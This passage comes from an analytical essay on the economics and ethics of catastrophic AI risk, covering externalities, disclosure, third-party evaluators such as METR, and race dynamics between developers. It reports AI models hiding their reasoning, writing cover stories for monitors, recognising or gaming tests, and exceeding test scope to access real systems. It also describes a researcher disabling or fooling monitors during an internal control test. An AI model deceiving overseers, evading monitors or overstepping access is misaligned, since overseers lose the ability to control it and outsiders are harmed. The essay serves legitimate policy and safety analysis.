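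A limit may therefore suit this risk better than a tax. Martin Weitzman argued in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that when harm rises steeply beyond some point, a government unsure of the costs should limit the activity directly, because a slightly wrong tax could allow far too much of it. The case for taxing to fund oversight is much stronger, since such a tax can work without getting the price right. A 1% tax on the $10 billion in the worked example would raise $100 million for independent testing.

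### What markets can price on their own

Moreira Tomei and colleagues think markets could do more of this without waiting for regulation. Besides insurance, they discuss audits, the standards large customers set for suppliers, and the checks investors make before investing. A bank that refuses to buy an untested model gives the developer a reason to test it. The paper describes uncertainty about AI risk as a market failure, because firms cannot measure their own risks or price the harm to outsiders.

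These mechanisms are better suited to the first of those tasks. The paper values an AI investment with the formula

risk-adjusted value = *E*(*X*) − *λσ*(*X*)

where *E*(*X*) is the expected private return, *σ*(*X*) measures how much the return could vary and *λ* is the investor's dislike of variation. In the worked example, the company expects $10 billion in earnings and a $1 billion loss, so *E*(*X*) is $9 billion. A 0.1% chance of losing $1 trillion makes *σ*(*X*) about $32 billion. If *λ* is 0.1, the release is worth about $5.8 billion to the investor, who tells the company to go ahead.

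A more cautious investor, with *λ* above about 0.28, would object. But no number in the calculation would change if the disaster killed 100 million people instead of 10 million, because the company cannot lose more than it is worth. The paper acknowledges that *E*(*X*) leaves out harm to outsiders unless somebody deliberately includes it.

Customers can protect themselves better than people who never buy an AI product, who have no bargaining power with its supplier. According to Moreira Tomei and colleagues, some AI suppliers now offer customers unlimited indemnities, meaning promises to cover their losses, because worried customers would otherwise not buy. The researchers do not claim that markets alone can protect society, and they see laws requiring standard disclosures as a way to make market pressure work.

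### Why the law leaves a gap

Heath says ethics should govern harmful conduct that the law cannot reach or has not yet reached. This excludes harms that lawmakers have decided are worth accepting. Suppose the dye works discharges a chemical that no law forbids. Heath's claim covers the discharge if the chemical is new and the legislature has not considered it, or if the legislature would like to ban it but inspectors cannot detect it. The claim does not cover the discharge if the legislature heard from the fishery, decided that the town needed the dye, and issued a permit for ten barrels a year.

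Only the permit gives the works a real defence, because a public body with authority over both parties has weighed the fishery's loss. A manager who refuses to use the permit is replacing the public's judgement with his own. If the legislature has not considered the chemical or cannot detect it, nobody has weighed the loss on the fishery's behalf, so the responsibility falls on the manager.

The gap around catastrophic AI risk exists mainly because lawmakers have not finished acting. In SB 53's opening findings, California's legislature wrote that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, which told developers that compliance would not be enough. Ziosi describes the law as a way of gathering evidence for future policy and says that it should not be the final chapter. Lawmakers who leave a risk unregulated while they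 gather evidence have not approved of developers taking it.

Part of the gap in the law would remain even if lawmakers worked faster. They could ban models that are likely to escape human control, but there is no reliable test for that, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Like a rule against advertisements that are true but misleading, such a ban would be hard to enforce because nobody could check whether companies complied. Developers know more about their own models than inspectors do, so they have more responsibility where the law can't be enforced.

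A government that asks companies to police themselves has not told them that a certain risk is acceptable. A developer could argue that it has in effect done so, because governments have heard the warnings for years and have decided not to act. This argument is most plausible for the US federal government, which has resisted large-scale regulation because it fears losing ground to China. But when Newsom vetoed the stricter California bill in 2024, he objected that the bill imposed stringent standards based on a model's size without considering whether anyone used the model in high-risk settings. He did not say the risk was acceptable.

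Some parts of the gap do look like deliberate choices. SB 53's findings mention a wish to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, so a small developer can fairly say that legislators considered its case and exempted it for now. Legislators also considered compulsory audits and dropped them, which gives a large developer some defence for not hiring an auditor. That defence is much weaker for creating a risk that an audit might have found, and weaker still if the developer lobbied against the audits.

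If Congress heard the evidence and voted to allow releases with a 0.1% chance of disaster, developers would have a much better answer to American critics. But Congress can't accept that risk on behalf of people in Nigeria or Indonesia, who have no vote in US elections and would die in the same disaster.

### The lawsuit to stop frontier AI

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint calls five practices unlawful:

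- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that could slip out of their developers' control

The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an old legal category for harms to a whole community, such as foul smoke. Much of their evidence comes from the companies' own leaders. The complaint quotes Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly".

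The plaintiffs want a court order that stops the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models. Private plaintiffs cannot collect damages under this law, so the suit could stop the risk without pricing it. As of 13 November, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

States are seeking similar orders. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that in September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that the request is still pending. After Florida filed, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, though the lawsuit may not have caused the pause. In October eight states sued OpenAI, seeking penalties and a ban on self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human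 values.

The nonprofits and Heath would agree about some of the five practices. A system that breaks into a stranger's computer harms someone outside the sale, and a developer that saves money by not preventing this is doing what the dye works does. But Heath would not object to artificial general intelligence itself. Inventing a better product is one of the competitive strategies he prefers, so he would ask whether the developer had pushed costs onto outsiders and how far it could have reduced them. His theory also covers conduct that no court would stop, such as skipping a cheap safety test that no law requires.

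In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), a dispute between competitors, California's Supreme Court said that a claim of unfairness must rest on a policy the legislature has declared or on a threat to competition. Heath similarly tells managers to look at the purposes behind regulation. The court also held that judges may not condemn conduct the legislature has permitted, but may condemn conduct it has failed to prohibit. The developers may argue that SB 53 permits what they do, but the plaintiffs can answer that a law requiring companies to report a danger does not permit them to create it.

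## What developers know about the risk and the public does not

Laws such as SB 53 rely mainly on disclosure because developers know far more about their models than anyone else does. In Heath's theory, this gap in knowledge is a separate market failure. It would be one even if AI endangered only paying customers, since a seller who hides a danger can charge the price of a safe product. Catastrophic risk also falls on outsiders, who cannot tell how large it is.

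Regulators with the power and the will to reduce a risk may still fail to act if they don't know how large it is. Suppose the company in the worked example has private tests showing that its release adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of disaster, while the public evidence suggests 0.001. A regulator is deciding whether to require the $2 billion testing programme that would halve the risk. It decides against the programme because the expected saving to outsiders, based on the public evidence, is only $500 million, when the true figure is $50 billion.

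### Trade secrets and hidden defects

Heath's theory cannot require firms to publish everything they know. He wants them to compete by inventing better products, and few would pay for research that rivals could copy immediately. But he also condemns the "now fat free" label, which is true but makes money only from shoppers who don't know better.

Suppose the food company also keeps its recipe secret. The recipe is valuable because rivals can't copy it, and shoppers can judge the taste and the price without knowing it. One way to tell a trade secret from a hidden defect is to ask what the firm would lose if it could tell the people affected without its rivals finding out. The food company would lose little by showing shoppers the recipe, but it would lose sales by telling them that the food had always been fat free.

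A single document may contain both a trade secret and evidence of a defect. A car maker's report on its brakes might describe a new design and list the times it failed in testing. The firm can keep the design secret and still publish the failures.

### People who buy nothing

Markets can sometimes correct information asymmetry on their own. Suppose three used cars are worth $9,000, $6,000 and $3,000, and a mechanic's certificate costs almost nothing. If no seller gets one, buyers will pay the average, $6,000, so the owner of the best car gets a certificate. Buyers then expect the other two cars to be worth $4,500 on average, so the owner of the $6,000 car gets one as well. Buyers can then work out that the car without a certificate is the worst. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out this argument in 1981.

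The market pressure on a company to disclose what it knows about a risk depends on buyers who can refuse to pay. A bystander may suspect the worst when an AI company says nothing about its tests, but she can't apply that pressure because she isn't a customer.

Whether her ignorance is an information asymmetry depends on how broadly one defines the term. The company does know facts that matter to her decisions, such as how to vote and whether to back up her files. But telling her does less good than telling a buyer. A buyer who hears about a bad gearbox can decline to buy the car, while a fishery that hears about the dumping still loses its catch unless it can move its nets or get somebody to stop the dumping. Silence towards bystanders is therefore mainly a way of keeping an externality unpriced, though it does some extra harm where they would have taken precautions.

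So developers' candour about the risk is not enough. Someone who buys shares in Anthropic after hearing Amodei put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25% has accepted a risk, but a farmer in Indonesia who hears the same estimate has not.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic provides the best evidence on what a developer knows privately, because it has let outsiders compare its public statements with its internal ones. The main outsider is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The practice began with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic published alongside METR's review. The report put the risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe through their own actions at "very low, but not fully negligible".

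METR has more than once accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected its evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from models automating research as very low. METR (2026) agreed, partly because of its own tests, but found that Anthropic had not shown this, because it had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as negative.

In August Anthropic published another risk report and raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". METR's reviewers assessed the rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They thought "low" was probably right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards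 would prevent it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

These reasons for judging the risk low matter as much as the judgment itself, because someone who learns only that the risk is low may expect it to stay low. A car that can't go faster than 20 miles an hour is fairly safe even with bad brakes, but people should hear about the brakes before the maker fits a bigger engine.

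The reviewers worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. As with the fat-free label, the public report could give readers too good an impression even if every sentence in it was true. This case is milder because Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

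METR had already tested the monitoring. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors in the same way.

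### The speed of research

In its next investigation, METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the acceleration came from AI helping with the research. Faster progress leaves governments and safety researchers less time to respond to each new model. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They estimated that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

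METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers can check only part of the assessment. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential details from helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and point out where they depended on redacted material.

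One difference in wording between the public and private versions is harder to defend as a trade secret. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

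In Anthropic's defence, it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public sentence was its honest best guess. But the sentence left out the company's doubt about the estimate, and it is hard to see how disclosing that doubt would have helped a rival build a better model. The doubt also mattered for Anthropic's safety rules. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

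### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company must submit before it sells shares to the public. In an amended version of 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, the company said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration, and Anthropic based its judgement on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

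American securities law makes a company liable to investors if its registration statement misleads them about something important. Bystanders have no comparable claim, although they could lose their lives and an investor can lose only what she paid for her shares. A filing written for investors also doesn't have to cover what bystanders most need to know. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's original filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). That may be a fair criticism of a company with Anthropic's stated mission, but a prospectus covers what could change the value of the shares, and bankruptcy could wipe out that value as completely as human extinction would.

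### Models that nobody can buy

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November, draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. It reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Mills's sources said that the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written a cover story for the people monitoring it. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

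OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

The sources are anonymous, and worried employees have more reason to call a reporter than contented ones. "Many" could mean dozens or thousands. But neither reply, as Mills quotes it, disputes the account. Anthropic had disclosed in August that it had an unreleased model, Model 2, which it had no plans to ship. The public therefore already knew that such models existed, but could not learn how worried the people working with them were.

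When a company keeps a model for internal use, no customer can test it, refuse it or demand a safer one. The company can still profit by using the model for research, and outsiders still bear the risk. Customers therefore put no pressure on companies to disclose information about their most capable models. That pressure has to come from employees, investors and governments. California requires summaries of internal risks, but they go to a state office rather than to the public.

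### Other developers

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have let outsiders see some of what they know. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in early 2026, METR tested internal models from all four companies, read the models' written reasoning and reviewed private evidence about the control of AI agents. METR then gave each company a private report. The companies decided which private evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control over its findings.

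OpenAI has gone further than Google or Meta in at least two cases. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and investigated the agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on that investigation, thinks a careful reader can interpret its evidence about as well as she can (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). METR's list of its main work includes no comparable investigation at Google or Meta. Neither company signed the Paris Call, whose signatories promise to disclose known risks.

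Ranking developers by how many of their failings are public would be a mistake, because a company that shares internal information will attract more detailed criticism than one that does not. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR called its access to Anthropic's research data "unprecedented". Cotra concludes that no company in the industry makes public safety claims that cover all the important questions about loss of control.

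### The case for secrecy

Some facts are dangerous to publish. If a developer explained exactly how its monitors fail, a thief or a model that had read the explanation could use it to get past them. A full account of how a model helped with a biological weapon might help somebody build one. When word of the PHP flaws leaked, website operators had to rush to repair their systems.

Secrecy can also slow rivals down, which protects a developer's profits. The developer may also sincerely believe that faster rivals would make everyone less safe. Under Heath's theory, the motive doesn't matter here, because firms may keep their inventions to themselves either way. Disclosing even a bare number can help a rival a little, since a company that learned AI had helped double Anthropic's pace might spend more on doing the same.

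These are good reasons for withholding methods, dangerous instructions and unrepaired weaknesses. They are much weaker reasons for withholding the size of a danger, the company's uncertainty about it, or a past failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such failure, which Anthropic disclosed in its August report. For eleven months, until April 2026, filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations. Admitting this embarrassed the company but did not show anyone how to make a weapon.

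Secrecy also makes it hard to tell honest companies from dishonest ones. When an earlier Anthropic model improved unusually fast, the company attributed the identifiable gains to human researchers rather than AI. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the company's concession that its most direct evidence was also what it was "least able to substantiate publicly". That may well be true, but a company with something to hide could say the same.

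An outside evaluator can read the secret evidence and vouch for the conclusion, but the public then has to trust the evaluator instead of the company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the public shouldn't trust METR, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can judge the evaluators. Publishing the evidence is a good answer to Gyges in general, but it fails where the company has redacted the most important evidence.

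### What the developers don't know either

Developers cannot disclose what they have been unable to find out. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. By August, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, meaning that models scored too well for the tests to reveal much more. Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Cotra adds that a good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to game the test.

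There is no information asymmetry when both parties are equally ignorant. If a buyer and a seller both know that a car has an even chance of breaking down, they can agree on a price that reflects that risk. A developer that does not know how dangerous its model is can avoid exploiting anyone's ignorance by saying so. It may still be imposing an externality, because bystanders bear the risk whether or not anyone can measure it.

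But a developer can also choose not to learn about a risk. The economists Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985) that a rule requiring sellers to publish their test results can lead them not to test. An AI company under such a rule might likewise avoid any experiment that could delay a profitable release. A duty to disclose therefore needs to come with a duty to investigate. The developer can usually investigate most cheaply because it already has the model and the records of what the model has done.

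### What the theory would require

Heath's duty not to create or exploit information asymmetries would require a frontier developer to give the public the same estimate of the danger that it uses internally, including its uncertainty. It would also have to publish unfavourable results as readily as favourable ones. If it withholds evidence, it should say what kind and why.

Outside access would also be necessary, because even a willing company can miss things. On 30 July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. In August it found a fourth incident in transcripts the search had missed, which it came across because it was assembling records to share with METR, an outside organisation. There is no sign that Anthropic had hidden this incident. Anthropic's *An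 alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Testers outside the company also provided evidence. In August, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of a test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in October.

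Companies may also interpret their own failures too kindly. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming a misconfiguration, rather than misaligned goals, for incidents in which its models hacked outsiders. The company later walked back the letter, and Amodei accepted that it could have handled the matter better. Evaluators therefore need the underlying records as well as the company's account.

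In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and compared them to supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. A developer could meet that objection by giving up its power to veto a review or to end access over an unwelcome finding, while keeping the right to remove dangerous or commercially valuable details.

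Somebody would still have to settle disputes about what counts as such a detail. METR's president told a Senate subcommittee in September that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain METR's full November report, including the parts that Anthropic redacted. Legislators can leak, so it might be safer to show the report to a small expert body sworn to secrecy. Either could act on the evidence without passing it to other developers, so a company that refused to show it to them could not give fear of helping rivals as its reason.

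## When competition between AI developers erodes safety

A developer may know that its model is dangerous, admit it, and release it anyway because it expects a rival to release a similar one. Heath's theory is better suited than most to judging this reason because it concerns people who are supposed to try to beat each other.

### Why a price war and a safety race look alike

Two AI companies must each decide whether to run costly safety tests before a release. If both run the tests, each earns $3 billion. If only one skips them, it reaches the market first and earns $4 billion, while its careful rival earns $1 billion. If both skip them, neither gets ahead, both release worse products, and each earns $2 billion.

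Each company earns more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does. It gets $4 billion instead of $3 billion if the other runs them, and $2 billion instead of $1 billion if the other skips them. So both skip them, and each earns $1 billion less than if both had run them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the bakeries that undercut each other faced one too.

The same profits could belong to two airlines deciding whether to cut their fares. Suppose each airline's fare cut saves passengers $4 billion, while each AI company that skips its tests imposes an expected cost of $10 billion on outsiders. In billions of dollars, the results are:

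| | Companies' profits | Public, if airlines cut fares | Public, if AI companies skip tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither does it | 3 and 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One does it | 4 and 1 | +4 | −10 |
| Both do it | 2 and 2 | +8 | −20 |

Companies and the public together gain $6 billion when both airlines cut fares and lose $22 billion when both AI companies skip their tests. The companies' profits are the same in both cases, so profits can't show whether competition is healthy. Heath's theory judges competition by its effect on the public, which means the airlines should stay in their dilemma and the AI companies should get out of theirs.

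Two companies that compete for years have one way to avoid a race in which both skip their tests. Each can run its tests as long as the other does, and stop testing for good if the other ever skips them. A company that skips its tests then gains $1 billion once and loses $1 billion in every later round. Testing is at least as profitable as skipping if the company values each round's profit at least half as much as the profit of the round before. Economists use the same reasoning to explain how airlines can keep fares high without an agreement. The strategy works only if each company can see what the other is doing and no single round decides the whole contest.

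### The race to the precipice

The best-known early model of an AI race has one round. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman circulated it in 2013, before any company sold AI systems like today's, and published it in 2016 as *Racing to the Precipice*.

Each team in the model has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is its capability minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everybody.

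A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore overtakes if *es* is greater than Δ, and the leader can prevent this by choosing a safety level no higher than Δ/*e*. If the capabilities are 0.9 and 0.6 and *e* is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity reduces that chance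 to 40%.

If no team knows any capability, even its own, all *n* teams choose the same safety level, *μ*/*ne*, up to a limit of 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, the average chance of disaster is:

| | No team knows any capability | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% |

Extra teams increase the danger because the top two are then likely to be closer together. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that information also increases the danger. A leader who can see a rival just behind will cut precautions to stay ahead, while a leader with no information cannot tell whether cutting them would change the result. The race is safer when capability matters more than risk-taking, as it does when *μ* is 4 instead of 1. The chance of disaster between two fully informed teams then falls from 67% to 23%.

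The teams in the model learn how fast their rivals are, whereas Heath's duties of disclosure mainly concern how dangerous a product is. The result about information therefore doesn't clearly count against making developers disclose more. In practice, though, the two kinds of information overlap. If a company discloses evidence that AI has doubled its pace, rivals learn about both its speed and the danger of its product.

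These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that a single victory decides the race and that teams cannot cooperate. In practice, the leading developers have overtaken each other for years without any of them winning outright.

### How companies might cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, looked for ways out of the dilemma. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They thought that many AI companies would prefer to be more careful if their rivals were too, and they listed five conditions that make this easier. Four of them correspond to the four payoffs in the two-company game:

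- Larger shared gains from caution raise the $3 billion.
- Better protection for a company that is careful alone raises the $1 billion.
- A smaller reward for cutting corners alone lowers the $4 billion.
- Larger shared losses when everybody cuts corners lower the $2 billion.

Their other condition is trust, which makes no difference in the original game because a company that is certain its rival will run the tests still earns more by skipping its own. But if the reward for being the only company to skip them falls from $4 billion to $2.5 billion, perhaps because big customers refuse to buy untested models, running the tests pays for any company that is more than two-thirds sure its rival will do the same. If, in addition, a company that tests alone earns $1.8 billion instead of $1 billion, it needs to be only 29% sure that its rival will test.

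To create these conditions, Askell and colleagues suggested correcting false beliefs about rivals, working together on shared research problems, opening development to oversight and rewarding companies that meet safety standards. They also admitted that being first may not be much of an advantage in AI, because latecomers can learn from the leader's research without paying for it. A smaller advantage gives companies less reason to rush.

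Later models let companies learn from experience. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses one in which companies tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. If the prize is very large, nobody regulates the companies, and skipping precautions makes development 50% faster, the companies as a group do better by being careful whenever the chance of disaster exceeds 33%. But they keep racing until it exceeds about 78%. The range between these figures is called the "dilemma zone". Like Tan's model, this one doesn't count the effects on outsiders, so it greatly understates how often a race is harmful.

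Bova and colleagues also studied private inspectors paid by the government. Paying inspectors only for each unsafe company they catch works badly, because when companies behave well, the inspectors earn nothing and stop investing in better tests. A better scheme pays them unless they miss something they should have found.

### Evidence of pressure today

Several developers have said they feel this pressure. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). In September, Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a commercial race to the bottom can make AI's risks worse. OpenAI has said that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it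 (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Developers may exaggerate the pressure from rivals, because it is a convenient explanation for doing what they wanted to do anyway.

Some companies' safety rules allow them to relax safeguards in response to competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In 2025 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy similarly allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, since Anthropic's own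 contribution to the risk would then be small. Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall danger and urge the US government to act. Developers revise these documents often, so the clauses are better evidence of how the two companies reasoned about rivals than of the rules they follow now.

A clause like this could in principle deter rivals from cutting safety, as the threat to stop testing does in the repeated game. But carrying out the threat mostly hurts the public. An airline that matches a rival's fare cut hurts the rival and helps passengers. In the two-company game, a developer that responds to a skipped test by skipping its own costs its rival $2 billion and the public another $10 billion.

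Anthropic has also shown that a leading company can hold back alone. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve alignment and the security of its model weights, and that no incident had forced the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities.

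The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks Anthropic's six-week delay will gain very little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

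The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic kept to it. Lifland estimates that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's model and find that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, scathingly compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

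These estimates measure how much later dangerous models will arrive, not how safe they will be. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect its next model from theft, the delay could reduce the risk considerably even if dangerous models arrive no later. Anthropic has not shown how much it will achieve in that time.

### "Rivals would do it anyway"

A company that offers this defence may mean that holding back would cost it too much, or that holding back would achieve nothing because a rival would create the same danger.

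High costs can only excuse a company for failing to act responsibly, because its duty to do so does not depend on what rivals do. In the worked example, a release earns $10 billion over two years, so a six-week delay would cost the company about $580 million in lost sales. A company worth $1 trillion can bear that loss, so its excuse is weak. A struggling company that would lose its investors has a better excuse. Anthropic's delay makes it harder for other leading developers to argue that competition rules out a six-week pause.

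The claim that holding back would achieve nothing could justify a release, not just excuse it, because a company that adds no danger imposes no extra cost on outsiders. However, the company has to be very sure that a rival would create the same danger anyway. In the worked example, the release imposes an expected cost of $100 billion if no rival would. If there is a 60% chance that one would, the release still adds $40 billion in expected cost. The added cost falls below the company's $10 billion in earnings only when that chance is above 90%.

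A market leader can rarely be sure that holding back would achieve nothing, since its closest rivals may be months behind, and the delay would at least give hospitals and banks time to repair their software. A company that is catching up has a stronger case for removing a safeguard, particularly if somebody has already published an open-weight model that gives criminals the same help. Removing a filter may be permissible when anyone can get the blocked answer elsewhere, because the filter then protects nobody, not because rivals have behaved badly. A prediction about rivals is much weaker evidence that a safeguard is useless, since two companies can each remove one that works because they expect the other to do the same.

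### "A careful company has to stay in front"

Amodei (2026) offers a more ambitious defence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says that Anthropic can start a "Race to the Top", in which its good practices put pressure on other companies to copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of those practices persuaded them to choose Anthropic, and says that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. A leading company has more of this influence, but Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

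Heath would call it a preferred strategy to compete for staff and customers by being safer. The problem arises when a company drops a precaution to keep its lead. Suppose a dye works keeps dumping its waste for one more year so that it can outsell its rivals and then persuade them to treat theirs. The fishery would lose $300,000 that year for the sake of a promise, and the dye works would decide whether the promise was worth that loss.

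Such a plan could make everyone safer, for example if a developer's lead added 0.1 percentage points to the risk of disaster but its influence cut the risk from its rivals by 0.3 points. That would give a careful company a good reason to enter the market and try to lead it, but not to skip a test it could run while keeping most of its influence. Amodei says that the Race to the Top works to some extent for companies that are not in the lead. The defence also isn't much of an excuse, because nobody forces a company to adopt this strategy, though an honest mistake about its effects deserves less blame than greed.

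Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws other companies into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers even Anthropic's own practices badly inadequate. The disagreement is largely factual. Spreading the best current practices is worth some acceleration if they are nearly good enough, but if they are far from it, having more time matters more than spreading them.

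### "A foreign state would win"

Amodei also argues that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and his main concern is China. This is partly a claim about ordinary competition. If a Chinese developer takes customers from an American one by charging less, they are market rivals, and Heath's theory applies to both. Under that theory, the American company must not cut its safety tests to match the price.

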